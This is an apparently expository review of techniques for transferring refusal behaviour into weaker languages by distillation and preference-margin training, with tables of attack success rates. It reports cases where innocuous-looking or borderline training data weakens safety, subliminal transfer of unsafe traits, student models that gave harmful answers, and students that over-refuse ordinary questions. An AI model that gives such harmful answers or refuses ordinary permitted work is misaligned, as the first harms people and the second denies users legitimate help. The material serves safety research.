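Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, Gemma-3-12B, to sort all the answers from the teacher, o1-mini. It labeled 57.2% simple refusals and 33.1% borderline, meaning technically safe but close to harmful content. The remaining 9.7% were neither, including nonsense and answers that complied with the request. The borderline answers come from o1-mini's habit of discussing a topic when it could have simply refused. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it condemned the regime but also discussed motorways and unemployment. After training, the Gemma student answered the same question with a list of themes that had appealed to Germans, including anti-Semitism.

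The idea that such text is dangerous goes back to He and colleagues, who searched the Alpaca instructions for the 100 harmless examples whose hidden states most resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on these raised its ASR to 71%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. They had removed malicious prompts and refusals beforehand, and many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. The result shows that harmless-looking text can do a lot of damage, but it is weak evidence about careful discussions of dangerous subjects.

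Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the idea directly by training the students again on the simple refusals alone. Llama's unsafe rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both lower than before any training. Gemma's was 12.0%. That removes more than half of the original rise, but is still over twice the 5.0% that Gemma started with. (The students' losses in mathematics remained.)

With the same teacher and students, the selection of answers determined whether two of the three models became safer or less safe. It is less certain that the borderline answers were responsible, because the filter also removed the "neither" group, cutting 43% of the data in total, and the experiment had no control with an equally large random cut. Zhang and colleagues also report no refusal rates for harmless requests. A student trained on 16,000 plain refusals might have learned to refuse nearly everything, which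 would also lower the unsafe rate.

The filter's side effect matters most for the second explanation, amplified weaknesses. If o1-mini failed as often on XSafety as on MultiJail, about 870 of its training answers were harmful, which could be enough to make the students less safe. He and colleagues found that 100 openly harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B's ASR from 0% to 65.8%, though their training set contained nothing else. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) also found that students pick up a teacher's errors disproportionately, although it did not study refusals. Most of o1-mini's failures would have been in the "neither" group, so the cleaning experiment can't distinguish their effect from that of the borderline answers. Checking whether the students fail on the same prompts as the teacher would help test this explanation. In at least one published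 case they don't. When asked in Korean about sending anthrax by post, o1-mini flatly refused, but the trained Llama gave advice on protective gloves.

One way to test for forgetting is to train a model on data unrelated to safety. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, training the same Gemma-2-2B on ordinary instructions and answers. Its ASR rose from 16.0% to 53.2% on SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, but only from 11.6% to 13.3% on HarmBench, another test. So, at least by one measure, Gemma can lose much of its safety training without being trained on any borderline refusals.

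Forgetting alone doesn't explain why the cleaned data made Llama and Qwen safer than they started. An experiment by Qin and colleagues also counts against forgetting as the main cause. As a baseline for their own method, they fine-tuned the same two models on safe answers to XSafety prompts in four languages, generated with GPT-4o. The average ASR on MultiJail, with invalid answers counted as failures, fell from 21.2% to 8.5% for Llama and from 21.7% to 17.1% for Qwen. Training on another model's text evidently doesn't have to weaken safety if the answers are reliably safe. It can still weaken safety outside the training languages, as Qwen's ASR in Javanese rose from 19.7% to 35.9%.

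Zhang and colleagues call forgetting the most significant cause, but their cleaning experiment suggests that the main cause is the content of the answers, at least for Llama and Qwen. Forgetting is a more likely cause of the part of Gemma's rise that cleaning didn't remove. Two more training runs would clarify the rest, one with only the "neither" group removed and one on a random 57% of the data.

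### SDRRL: copying the model's own English answers

A developer can avoid a foreign teacher's style and faults by using the model's own answers from the strong language. The best-known method of this kind is SDRRL (self-distillation from resource-rich languages), which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*. They designed it for general ability in weaker languages, but the same steps work for refusals:

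1. The model answers a set of English questions in English. The training set mixes these answers with the dataset's original ones.
2. A translation system translates questions and answers into the target language. A second model scores each translation, and the developer discards those below 0.8.
3. Each example appears in four combinations. For a harmful question and Swahili, these are an English question with an English refusal, a Swahili question with an English refusal, an English question with a Swahili refusal, and a Swahili question with a Swahili refusal.
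4. In the questions, a program replaces words with their dictionary translations, each with a probability of 15%. The answers stay as they are.
5. A small set of existing sentence pairs supplies translation and sentence-completion exercises, so that the model also sees natural text in the target language.

The student then trains on all of this with the ordinary output loss. The combinations in step 3 are meant to bring the two languages' representations closer, although the loss only compares text.

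Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing it, using Llama-2-7B and 14 target languages. When they replaced the model's own answers with the dataset's, average reading-comprehension accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.6% in the target languages and from 66.3% to 65.1% in English. Leaving out the two mixed-language combinations lowered the target-language figure to 49.6%. Training only on the exercises from step 5 gave 41.3%, so these exercises are useful only as a supplement.

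SDRRL can make a model only as safe in other languages as it is in English, because it translates the model's English answers, including any that comply with harmful requests. It also depends on machine translation, which tends to be worst in the languages that need the most help. Qin and colleagues put the cost of data at $450 for SDRRL and $650 for fine-tuning on safe answers written for every target language. In their tests, SDRRL lowered the average ASR of both Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

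### Training in English only

The option that takes the least work is to skip the weak language, fine-tune on safe English answers, and hope that the improvement carries over. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, tested this for Italian with small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. English-only fine-tuning sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian data did not reliably fix this. Bilingual fine-tuning repeatedly did worse than other methods, while changing the prompt was generally effective. Italian is a high-resource language that shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English, so scarce data can't be the only reason transfer fails.

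*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that English-only alignment, here through preference training, did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. The language of the reasoning also matters for models that reason before they answer. In a small experiment in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili (2026) got better results by translating the reasoning in the training data than by aligning the model only in English, often even on English tests.

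### Signs of failure, and repairs

Reviewing a sample of the training data can reveal some problems before training. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, had native speakers review a tenth of their machine-translated training data. The reviewers judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, but no more than 2% in any other language. A similar review of the teacher's answers will show how many are failures or long discussions. The developer can then drop the failures and replace the discussions with short refusals. The developer should also add harmless requests with helpful answers so that the student doesn't learn to refuse everything. Filtering doesn't remove all risk, because *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe traits can pass to a student even through filtered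 data.

If invalid answers fall after training and unsafe ones rise by a matching amount, as with Qwen in Swahili, the student has become more fluent but not safer. If invalid answers rise and unsafe ones fall, as in three of the Llama runs, it has lost coherence. Both patterns are easy to miss in a single ASR figure or a single run. Testing in English can also mislead. When Hawkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on harmless Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, while training in other languages generally made it comply less in English. Another warning sign is a student that answers in the wrong language, which SDRRL's mixed-language examples are meant to reduce. However, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports that forcing the right language can reduce safety in smaller models such as Llama-8B.

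If forgetting is the problem, weaker updates may help. Hawkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on harmless Portuguese data with a stronger and a weaker LoRA setting. Its compliance with harmful English requests rose from 30.2% to 72.0% with the stronger setting and to 36.8% with the weaker one. The weaker setting helped less in Portuguese, where compliance rose from 17.7% to 60.3% with the stronger setting and to 42.5% with the weaker one.

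Budathoki and colleagues propose training without the special tokens that mark chat turns, then restoring them when people use the model. With ordinary fine-tuning, this limited Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench to 28.7%, compared with 53.2% when the tokens were kept, but on HarmBench the rate was higher without them (20.4% versus 13.3%). They trained only on harmless instructions, so it isn't clear whether a student would learn new refusals just as well without the tokens.

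Other repairs change what the teacher writes about. In Ishmam and Marino's method, the student attempts a task, then the teacher finds the first mistake and rewrites everything from there in the student's style. On web tasks this beat the alternatives by 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points. The teacher can also grade the student's answers in words, although *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) notes that such repeated queries are expensive. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids these queries by training a separate model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It then rewards the student for answers that pass as the teacher's. In tests of general chat quality, this consistently did better than fine-tuning on the teacher's text. All three methods train on the student's own attempts and need only text from the teacher.

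## Copying token distributions

A developer who runs the teacher directly can see its token probabilities and train the student on them. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) explains that these probabilities preserve more of the teacher's uncertainty than its text does.

### The first token of a refusal

Suppose a model has four plausible first tokens for its reply to a harmful request. "I" and "Sorry" usually begin a refusal, "Sure" begins a harmful answer, and "The" could begin either. With cross-entropy or forward KL, a training step pushes each token's logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. The table compares the pushes when the target is one sampled answer that starts with "I" and when it is the teacher's full distribution.

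| First token | Teacher | Student | Push from the sampled answer | Push from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 70% | 20% | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Sorry | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Sure | 3% | 60% | −0.60 | −0.57 |
| The | 7% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Training on the sampled answer makes "Sorry" less likely, although "Sorry" begins a good refusal and the student already uses it too rarely. Training on the full distribution makes both refusals more likely. The sampled answer also has a 3% chance of starting with "Sure", in which case the push on "Sure" would be +0.40 and the student would learn to comply more often. With the full distribution, the push on "Sure" is always −0.57.

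Over many sampled answers these errors would average out, but most training sets contain only one per prompt.

### What forward and reverse KL reward

The two directions of the KL divergence rank imperfect students differently, which matters because a real student never matches the teacher everywhere.

Forward KL mainly penalises a student for leaving out something the teacher does, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for doing something the teacher would not. In the three-token example from the start, the coin-flipper complied with 47% of harmful requests and the stubborn refuser with 1.5%. The coin-flipper is 1.4 times as far from the teacher as the refuser under forward KL, and 3.4 times as far under reverse KL.

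Reverse KL therefore suits a student whose main fault is something it does too often, such as complying. Its disadvantage is a loss of variety. A student that began every reply with "I" would have a reverse KL of only 0.36 from the teacher in the table above, but an infinite forward KL, because it would assign zero probability to three tokens that the teacher sometimes uses.

Qin and colleagues compared the two directions of KL in their own method, which the next sections describe. Reverse KL gave a lower ASR with both models on both tests. On MultiJail, Qwen3-8B's ASR was 10.0% with reverse KL and 12.8% with forward KL, while Llama-3-8B's was 2.0% with reverse and 2.7% with forward. On 500 harmful questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures, in the same order, were 7.6% and 9.5% for Qwen and 1.8% and 3.8% for Llama. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average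 of the two, gave an ASR between those of reverse and forward KL in every case.

### Training on the student's own text

The student in the example starts with "Sure" 60% of the time, while only 3% of the teacher's answers start that way. If the student trains on the teacher's text, it gets almost no examples of what to write after "Sure".

In on-policy training, the student writes the answer, mistakes included, and the teacher supplies its token probabilities at every position. At the first position, the loss penalises the student for favouring "Sure". After an opening such as "Sure, you will need", the loss trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. If the teacher would break off and refuse, the student learns to do the same. If the teacher would carry on with the recipe, the student learns nothing useful there. On-policy training therefore needs a teacher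 that can recover from a bad opening it didn't write.

### Multilingual Self-Distillation, step by step

Qin and colleagues combine these ideas in Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD). They illustrate it with a Javanese question about building a bomb:

1. The student receives the Javanese question. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also receives the question in English and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Javanese.
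2. One of them writes an answer. In the on-policy version this is the student, and in the off-policy version the teacher.
3. Both models read that answer and compute their next-token distributions at each of its $n$ positions, each with its own version of the prompt.
4. The loss is the average reverse KL over the positions, with a weight $\tilde w_t$ for each:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \tilde w_t \, \mathrm{KL}(p_S \parallel p_T)_t$$

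5. Training updates the student and leaves the teacher as it was.

The developer needs the harmful questions in both languages but no model answers. The training questions came from XSafety in four languages, not including Javanese, so the Javanese results measure how far the behaviour spreads. Training reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by 34% for Llama-3-8B and 39% for Qwen3-8B in the four training languages, and by 30% and 33% in the six others. Most of the reduction therefore carried over to the other languages.

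One published example suggests that the student can also get better at understanding the question. Before training, Qwen3-8B mistook a Swahili question about prostitution for one about a wedding. After training, its English reasoning identified the subject and addressed whether the request was illegal or harmful, but its Swahili answer was still incoherent.

### How the weights work

To emphasise the tokens that decide between refusing and complying, MSD multiplies two numbers at each position. The teacher's weight is high when the teacher is confident. It uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, rescaled so that their probabilities $\bar p_T$ add up to one, and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

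$$w^T = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{a} \bar p_T(a) \log \bar p_T(a)}{\log 32}$$

If all 32 tokens are equally likely, the entropy takes its maximum value, log 32, and the weight is 0. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0 and the weight is 1. The student's weight is high when the student gives little probability to the teacher's favourite token, $a^*$:

$$w^S = 1 - p_S(a^*)$$

For the first token in the table above, the teacher's entropy is 0.70 × 0.357 + 0.20 × 1.609 + 0.03 × 3.507 + 0.07 × 2.659 = 0.863. Dividing by log 32 (3.466) gives 0.25, so the teacher's weight is 0.75. The student assigns "I" a probability of 20%, so its weight is 0.80, and the product of the two weights is 0.60.

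Suppose the answer continues "I can" and the next token is "'t". The teacher assigns this token almost all of its probability, and the student assigns it 98%. The teacher's weight is about 1 and the student's is 0.02, so their product is 0.02. MSD then rescales the products to average 1 over the answer. If the answer had only these two positions, their final weights would be 1.94 and 0.06.

The formulas give a high weight to tokens where a confident teacher and the student disagree, whether the disagreement concerns safety or only wording. If the teacher strongly favoured "I" and the student gave 90% to "Sorry", the token would get a high weight, although both words begin refusals. To check whether the weights favour safety-critical tokens, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the safety-critical parts of answers to 1,000 questions without seeing the weights. In Qwen3-8B the average product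 was 0.189 on safety-critical tokens and 0.112 on the others, and in Llama-3-8B it was 0.182 and 0.117. The weights were therefore higher on safety-critical tokens, but only by a factor of about 1.6.

### What each part contributes

The next table gives the average ASR on MultiJail's ten languages, with invalid answers counted as failures.

| Model | Before | Off-policy, unweighted | Off-policy, weighted | On-policy, unweighted | On-policy, weighted |
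|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 13.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 11.3% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the distillation itself. The weights helped in every case, usually by one to three points.

On-policy training was clearly better for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. The choice mattered less for the newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Off-policy training gave both a lower ASR on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the order reversed for Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.5 as the judge and for Llama-3-8B with GLM-5.2 as the judge. These differences are probably too small to matter.

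The teacher's failures limit what a student can learn. With the English context, the Qwen3-8B teacher had an ASR of 5.7%, and its on-policy student had 10.0%. Swahili accounts for 6.8 of the student's 10 points, mostly because of invalid answers. Llama-3-8B's student had a lower ASR than its teacher, at 2.0% against 3.8%. Reverse KL may explain this, since it favours the teacher's usual behaviour over its occasional failures.

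The strong language doesn't have to be English. When Qin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B's teacher the question and the instruction in Chinese, the on-policy ASR was 11.8%.

### Why a ready-made refusal did damage

The teacher's extra information mattered more than the weights. Qin and colleagues tried leaving out the English question or the instruction, and tried giving the teacher a finished refusal. They measured general knowledge with MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects in 15 languages. All the runs in the table were on-policy.

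| What the teacher received | Llama-3-8B, ASR | Llama-3-8B, MMMLU | Qwen3-8B, ASR | Qwen3-8B, MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question and instruction | 2.0% | 48.16 | 10.0% | 66.76 |
| English question only | 7.0% | 30.31 | 15.6% | 66.18 |
| Instruction only | 8.0% | 34.56 | 11.6% | 67.19 |
| Finished refusal | 11.6% | 18.58 | 11.7% | 66.74 |
| (Model before training) | 21.2% | 48.17 | 21.7% | 64.65 |

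Showing the teacher the finished refusal cut Llama's MMMLU score from 48.17 to 18.58 and gave the worst ASR of its four trained versions. Qin and colleagues suspect shortcut learning and leaked information. A teacher that can see the refusal can predict the next token by copying instead of judging the question, and its probabilities then reflect the wording of that refusal. The student can't see the refusal, so the easiest way to match the teacher is to make refusal phrases more likely after any prompt. The weights could make this worse, because a copying teacher is very confident and the student will often disagree with it about arbitrary wording.

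The score fits this explanation. Guessing among four options would give about 25, so a model at 18.58 is probably often failing to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refuses, and not just forgetting facts. Llama's score fell to a similar 17.65 when Qin and colleagues fine-tuned it on written safe answers. Distillation becomes roughly the same as this fine-tuning if the teacher puts nearly all its probability on a fixed text.

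Qin and colleagues also cite related work on mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues found that a teacher with rich information in its context stops expressing uncertainty. Its students improved quickly on familiar problems but did worse on unfamiliar ones, where expressing uncertainty and changing course helps.

But the leak can't fully explain the loss. Llama also lost 37% of its score when the teacher had only the English question and 28% when it had only the instruction, and neither contains an answer to copy. Qwen3-8B lost nothing in any version, possibly because it reasons at length before it answers. Its training answers had 458 tokens each, compared with Llama's 136, so refusal phrases made up less of what it learned from. Developers who change the teacher's context should therefore retest general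 knowledge on their own model, even if the change looks harmless.

### When copying distributions makes a student less safe

After their disappointing results with o1-mini's text, Zhang and colleagues expected that a teacher's probabilities would have worked better. They then found contrary evidence in *To distill or not to distill*, an anonymous submission to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, which compared distillation from soft labels, logits and text. They report that all three weakened safety and that logits did 50% more damage than text. The paper attributed the damage to growing uncertainty about individual tokens in safety tests and to shifts in the meaning of the answers. Zhang and colleagues' summary doesn't give the paper's models, its training prompts or whether the students wrote the training text, and those details could determine whether it contradicts the MSD results.

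Budathoki and colleagues ran a comparable experiment and described its design fully. They distilled larger models into smaller ones of the same family: Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. They trained on Dolly, a set of about 11,400 ordinary instructions with answers and no safety training data. The loss was half cross-entropy on the written answers and half forward KL to the teacher. They also tried reverse KL, and fine-tuning on the answers alone. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench when the training data used the normal chat format.

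| Student and test | Before | Outputs only | With forward KL | With reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 30.3% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 26.6% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 41.3% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 29.4% |

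Every method made every student less safe. Forward KL was worse than copying outputs alone in three of the six rows and slightly better in the other three. Reverse KL did less damage than forward KL in all six. So copying distributions can do more harm than copying outputs, as the ICLR submission found, but it doesn't always.

The damage also depended heavily on the format. With the same teacher and instructions, Llama's HarmBench rate rose to 13.4% when only the student's text contained the chat markers and to 39.8% when the teacher's text did too.

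Distillation in chat format also changed how the students represented harm. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 with the original direction, and in Gemma the gap between the two groups of prompts halved. Matching the teacher on ordinary text evidently doesn't preserve the student's representation of harm.

### What could reconcile the results

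MSD made models safer, while Budathoki's distillation made them less safe. The experiments differ in at least three ways: whether teacher and student are the same model, where the training text comes from, and what the prompts are about. Another comparison helps separate these differences. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to the safety prompts, with the much larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

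| Student | Teacher | Prompts | Student writes the text? | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Same model with English context | Safety | Yes | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same model with English context | Safety | No | 21.7% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Safety | Yes | 21.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | No | 17.7% | 30.8% |

(The first three rows use MultiJail and the last uses HarmBench, so only the direction of change is comparable.)

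The second row shows that training on the teacher's text doesn't have to make a student less safe, and the third shows the same for using a different teacher, so the prompts are the most likely explanation. When the prompts are harmful, the teacher's distributions contain its refusals, and the loss directly trains the behaviour the developer wants. The teacher's refusals never appear with ordinary prompts, so the student learns to be helpful in the teacher's way while nothing in the loss preserves its own tendency to refuse.

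However, no experiment has changed only the prompts, and a different teacher and off-policy training may be harmful together. Training Qwen3-8B from Qwen3-32B on ordinary prompts, with everything else unchanged, would test the explanation. Budathoki's teachers may also have been less safe than they seem. The paper describes them in one place as already fine-tuned, and fine-tuning on the same data in chat format raised Gemma-2-9B's ASR on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. The students could have inherited some of their safety losses, and *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that such losses can pass to a student even through harmless data.

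Safety prompts are not enough by themselves either. Zhang and colleagues used XSafety too, and o1-mini's answers still made their students less safe. The teacher also has to respond well to those prompts, and a developer can check this by measuring its ASR in the exact context it will have during training.

### Practical limits

A developer can be left with only the teacher's text if the teacher's token probabilities are hidden or its vocabulary differs from the student's. Neither problem arises in self-distillation as long as the developer has the model's weights.

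Storing the probabilities takes a lot of space. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one position takes roughly 256 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Answers of 136 tokens to the 2,800 XSafety questions in each of four languages would take about 390 gigabytes. Keeping only the most likely tokens saves space, but *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proved that this gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. If a developer kept only the top two tokens in the first example and rescaled them, "I" would rise from 70% to 78% and "Sure" would fall from 3% to zero. Losing "Sure" might be welcome here, but the same cut would remove rare tokens that the student ought to learn.

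On-policy training can't use stored probabilities because the student's text changes as it learns, so the teacher has to run alongside the student. On one GPU, a pass through the data took Qin and colleagues 2.1 hours for Llama-3-8B and 3.0 hours for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 1.1 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Computing the weights added less than a minute.

MSD also depends on good translations of the questions. If the English version means something different from the Swahili one, the teacher reasons about the wrong request, and the student learns to answer the Swahili question as if it were that request.

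## Copying preference margins

A preference margin is the difference between a model's scores for a good and a bad answer. It is a single number for each pair of answers, while the token distributions for a few thousand answers can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The developer has the teacher score each pair in English and the student score the translated pair, then trains the student until its margin matches the teacher's.

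### Where the margin comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model* learns from human comparisons to give every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $r(x,y)$. The language model then learns to earn a high average score, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give the formula for the model that does best on this objective:

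$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

It takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards high-scoring answers. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the results add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the formula for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

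Any language model therefore has an *implicit reward*, the reward for which it would be the best possible model. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt:

$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}}), \qquad m = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

The difference in reward is $\beta$ times the amount by which the model's margin $m$ exceeds the reference model's margin. Rafailov et al. (2023) used this to create DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a reward model.

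The cancellation is also the reason to copy reward differences rather than single rewards. A Swahili prompt and its English translation have different, unknown values of $Z$, so comparing the reward of a Swahili refusal with that of an English one would mean little. The reward difference between two responses to the same prompt does not contain $Z$, so it can be compared across the two languages.

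### What each method does with the size of the margin

The many losses related to DPO differ mainly in the size of the margin they train toward. In the table, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\bar m$ is a margin with each log-probability divided by the number of tokens in the answer. The last three columns show how strongly each loss pushes the margin up (+) or down (−) when the margin is 0, 1 or 3, assuming one-token answers, $\beta = 1$ and a reference model with no preference.

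| Method | Loss for one pair | At 0 | At 1 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}}))$ | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| SimPO, with $\gamma = 1$ | $-\log \sigma(\beta \bar m - \gamma)$ | +0.73 | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| DPO with an offset, $\delta = 2$ | $-\log \sigma(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}}) - \delta)$ | +0.88 | +0.73 | +0.27 |
| IPO, with a target of 1 | $(m - m_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | +2.00 | 0 | −4.00 |
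| Reward-model distillation, teacher's difference 1.58 | $(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}}) - (r^+ - r^-))^2$ | +3.16 | +1.16 | −2.84 |
| MPO, teacher's margin 1.58 | $(\beta \bar m_S - \bar m_T)^2$ | +3.16 | +1.16 | −2.84 |

DPO, SimPO and DPO with an offset always push the preference margin higher, however large it already is. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO's loss is lowest when every margin is infinite, provided that no answer is preferred in one pair and dispreferred in another and that the model is flexible enough. This holds for any $\beta$, which only changes how fast the margins grow.

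*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, so that long and short answers are comparable. Its constant $\gamma$ makes training keep widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers for longer, but doesn't cap that gap. The same is true of the offset that Amini and colleagues add to DPO, which is larger for pairs with a bigger difference in quality. They tested it on reducing toxic text from GPT-Neo-2.7B. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely lowered toxicity, while the version with offsets cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the two were closer. Knowing how much better an answer is seems to help most when data is scarce.

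IPO (identity preference optimisation), from Azar, Rowland and colleagues' *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, does set a limit. It pulls every margin to the same constant above the reference model's margin. This has two disadvantages for a weak domain:

- The target depends on where the model started. Suppose the untrained model prefers a harmful Swahili answer by 3 and the constant is 1. The loss reaches zero while the model still prefers the harmful answer by 2. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this can happen whenever the reference model's mistake is larger than the constant.
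- One constant can't fit every pair. If answer C is better than B by 1, and B is better than A by 1, then C should be better than A by 2. IPO wants that difference to be 1 as well. Training on all three pairs shrinks the distance between A and C from 2 to 1.33, as a result by Fisch and colleagues implies, even though the extra pair confirms that C is better.

Fisch and colleagues instead take the target for each pair from a teacher, here a separate reward model. IPO is the special case in which every preferred answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. They compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, after skewing the preferences in the training data by length. When the data favoured short summaries and the final judge did not, this distillation beat both DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data, distillation from one reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of direct comparisons.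 Copying a margin therefore helped when the preference data was misleading, which is also the usual problem with machine-translated pairs.

### The margin in six languages

MPO (multilingual reward gap optimisation), the method of Zhao and colleagues, applies the idea across languages. Before training, the team checked whether margins are related to safety. They took 100 English preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, translated them with Google Translate, and measured the average margin per token in each language. They then asked the same 100 questions and measured the ASR, which they define to include invalid answers. Each cell below gives the margin and then the ASR.

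| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58, 9% | 2.32, 0% | 1.87, 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36, 22% | 0.69, 9% | 1.81, 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60, 15% | 0.76, 4% | 0.78, 20% |
| Korean | 0.29, 50% | 0.44, 14% | 0.69, 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04, 55% | 0.42, 24% | 0.14, 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05, 57% | 0.41, 26% | 0.20, 98% |

Within a model, a larger margin almost always goes with a lower ASR. Only three of the 45 possible comparisons between two languages in the same model go the other way. Two of these, Bengali against Swahili in Llama and English against Chinese in Qwen, are small enough to be noise. The third is too large to be noise, because Qwen's ASR is 29 points higher in Swahili than in Bengali despite its larger margin in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen often writes something unrelated to the question in both languages, and it scored only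 2.4 out of 10 for following instructions in Swahili. A margin compares two finished answers, so it doesn't show whether the model would write either of them.

The margin is less useful for comparing models. Gemma in Chinese and Qwen in Korean both have a margin of 0.69, but their ASRs are 9% and 21%. The correlation also depends on the formula. With DPO's version, without dividing by length and with the pretrained base model as the reference, Llama's margin was 27.0 in English, 29.8 in Swahili and 32.2 in Bengali, so the least safe languages had the largest margins.

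Poor command of the language might explain part of the pattern. If a model assigns about the same low probability to all Bengali text, its margin will be close to zero and its answers will be bad, whatever it has learned about safety. A correlation can't rule this out, so it is important to measure how the ASR responds when training changes the margin.

### One step of MPO

For each pair, MPO computes the margin in English with a frozen copy of the model, $\bar m_T$, and the margin in the weak language with the model in training, $\bar m_S$. (A second term, which keeps the English hidden states in place, does not affect the calculation here.) The loss and its gradient are:

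$$L = (\beta \bar m_S - \bar m_T)^2, \qquad \nabla L = 2\beta\,(\beta \bar m_S - \bar m_T)\,\nabla \bar m_S$$

With Llama's average margins and $\beta = 1$, the difference is 0.05 − 1.58 = −1.53 and the loss is 2.34. The gradient's multiplier, 2 × (−1.53) = −3.06, is negative. Training moves against the gradient, so the step increases the Swahili margin.

Suppose the safe answer has an average log-probability of −1.00 per token and the harmful one −1.05, and that training can adjust these two numbers directly. With a step size of 0.1, the safe answer rises by 0.306 to −0.694 and the harmful one falls by 0.306 to −1.356. The typical probability of a token goes from 37% to 50% in the safe answer and from 35% to 26% in the harmful one. The margin is now 0.66, the loss is 0.84, and the next update will be 40% smaller. In a real model, the step changes weights that both answers share, so the two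 log-probabilities may not move in opposite directions.

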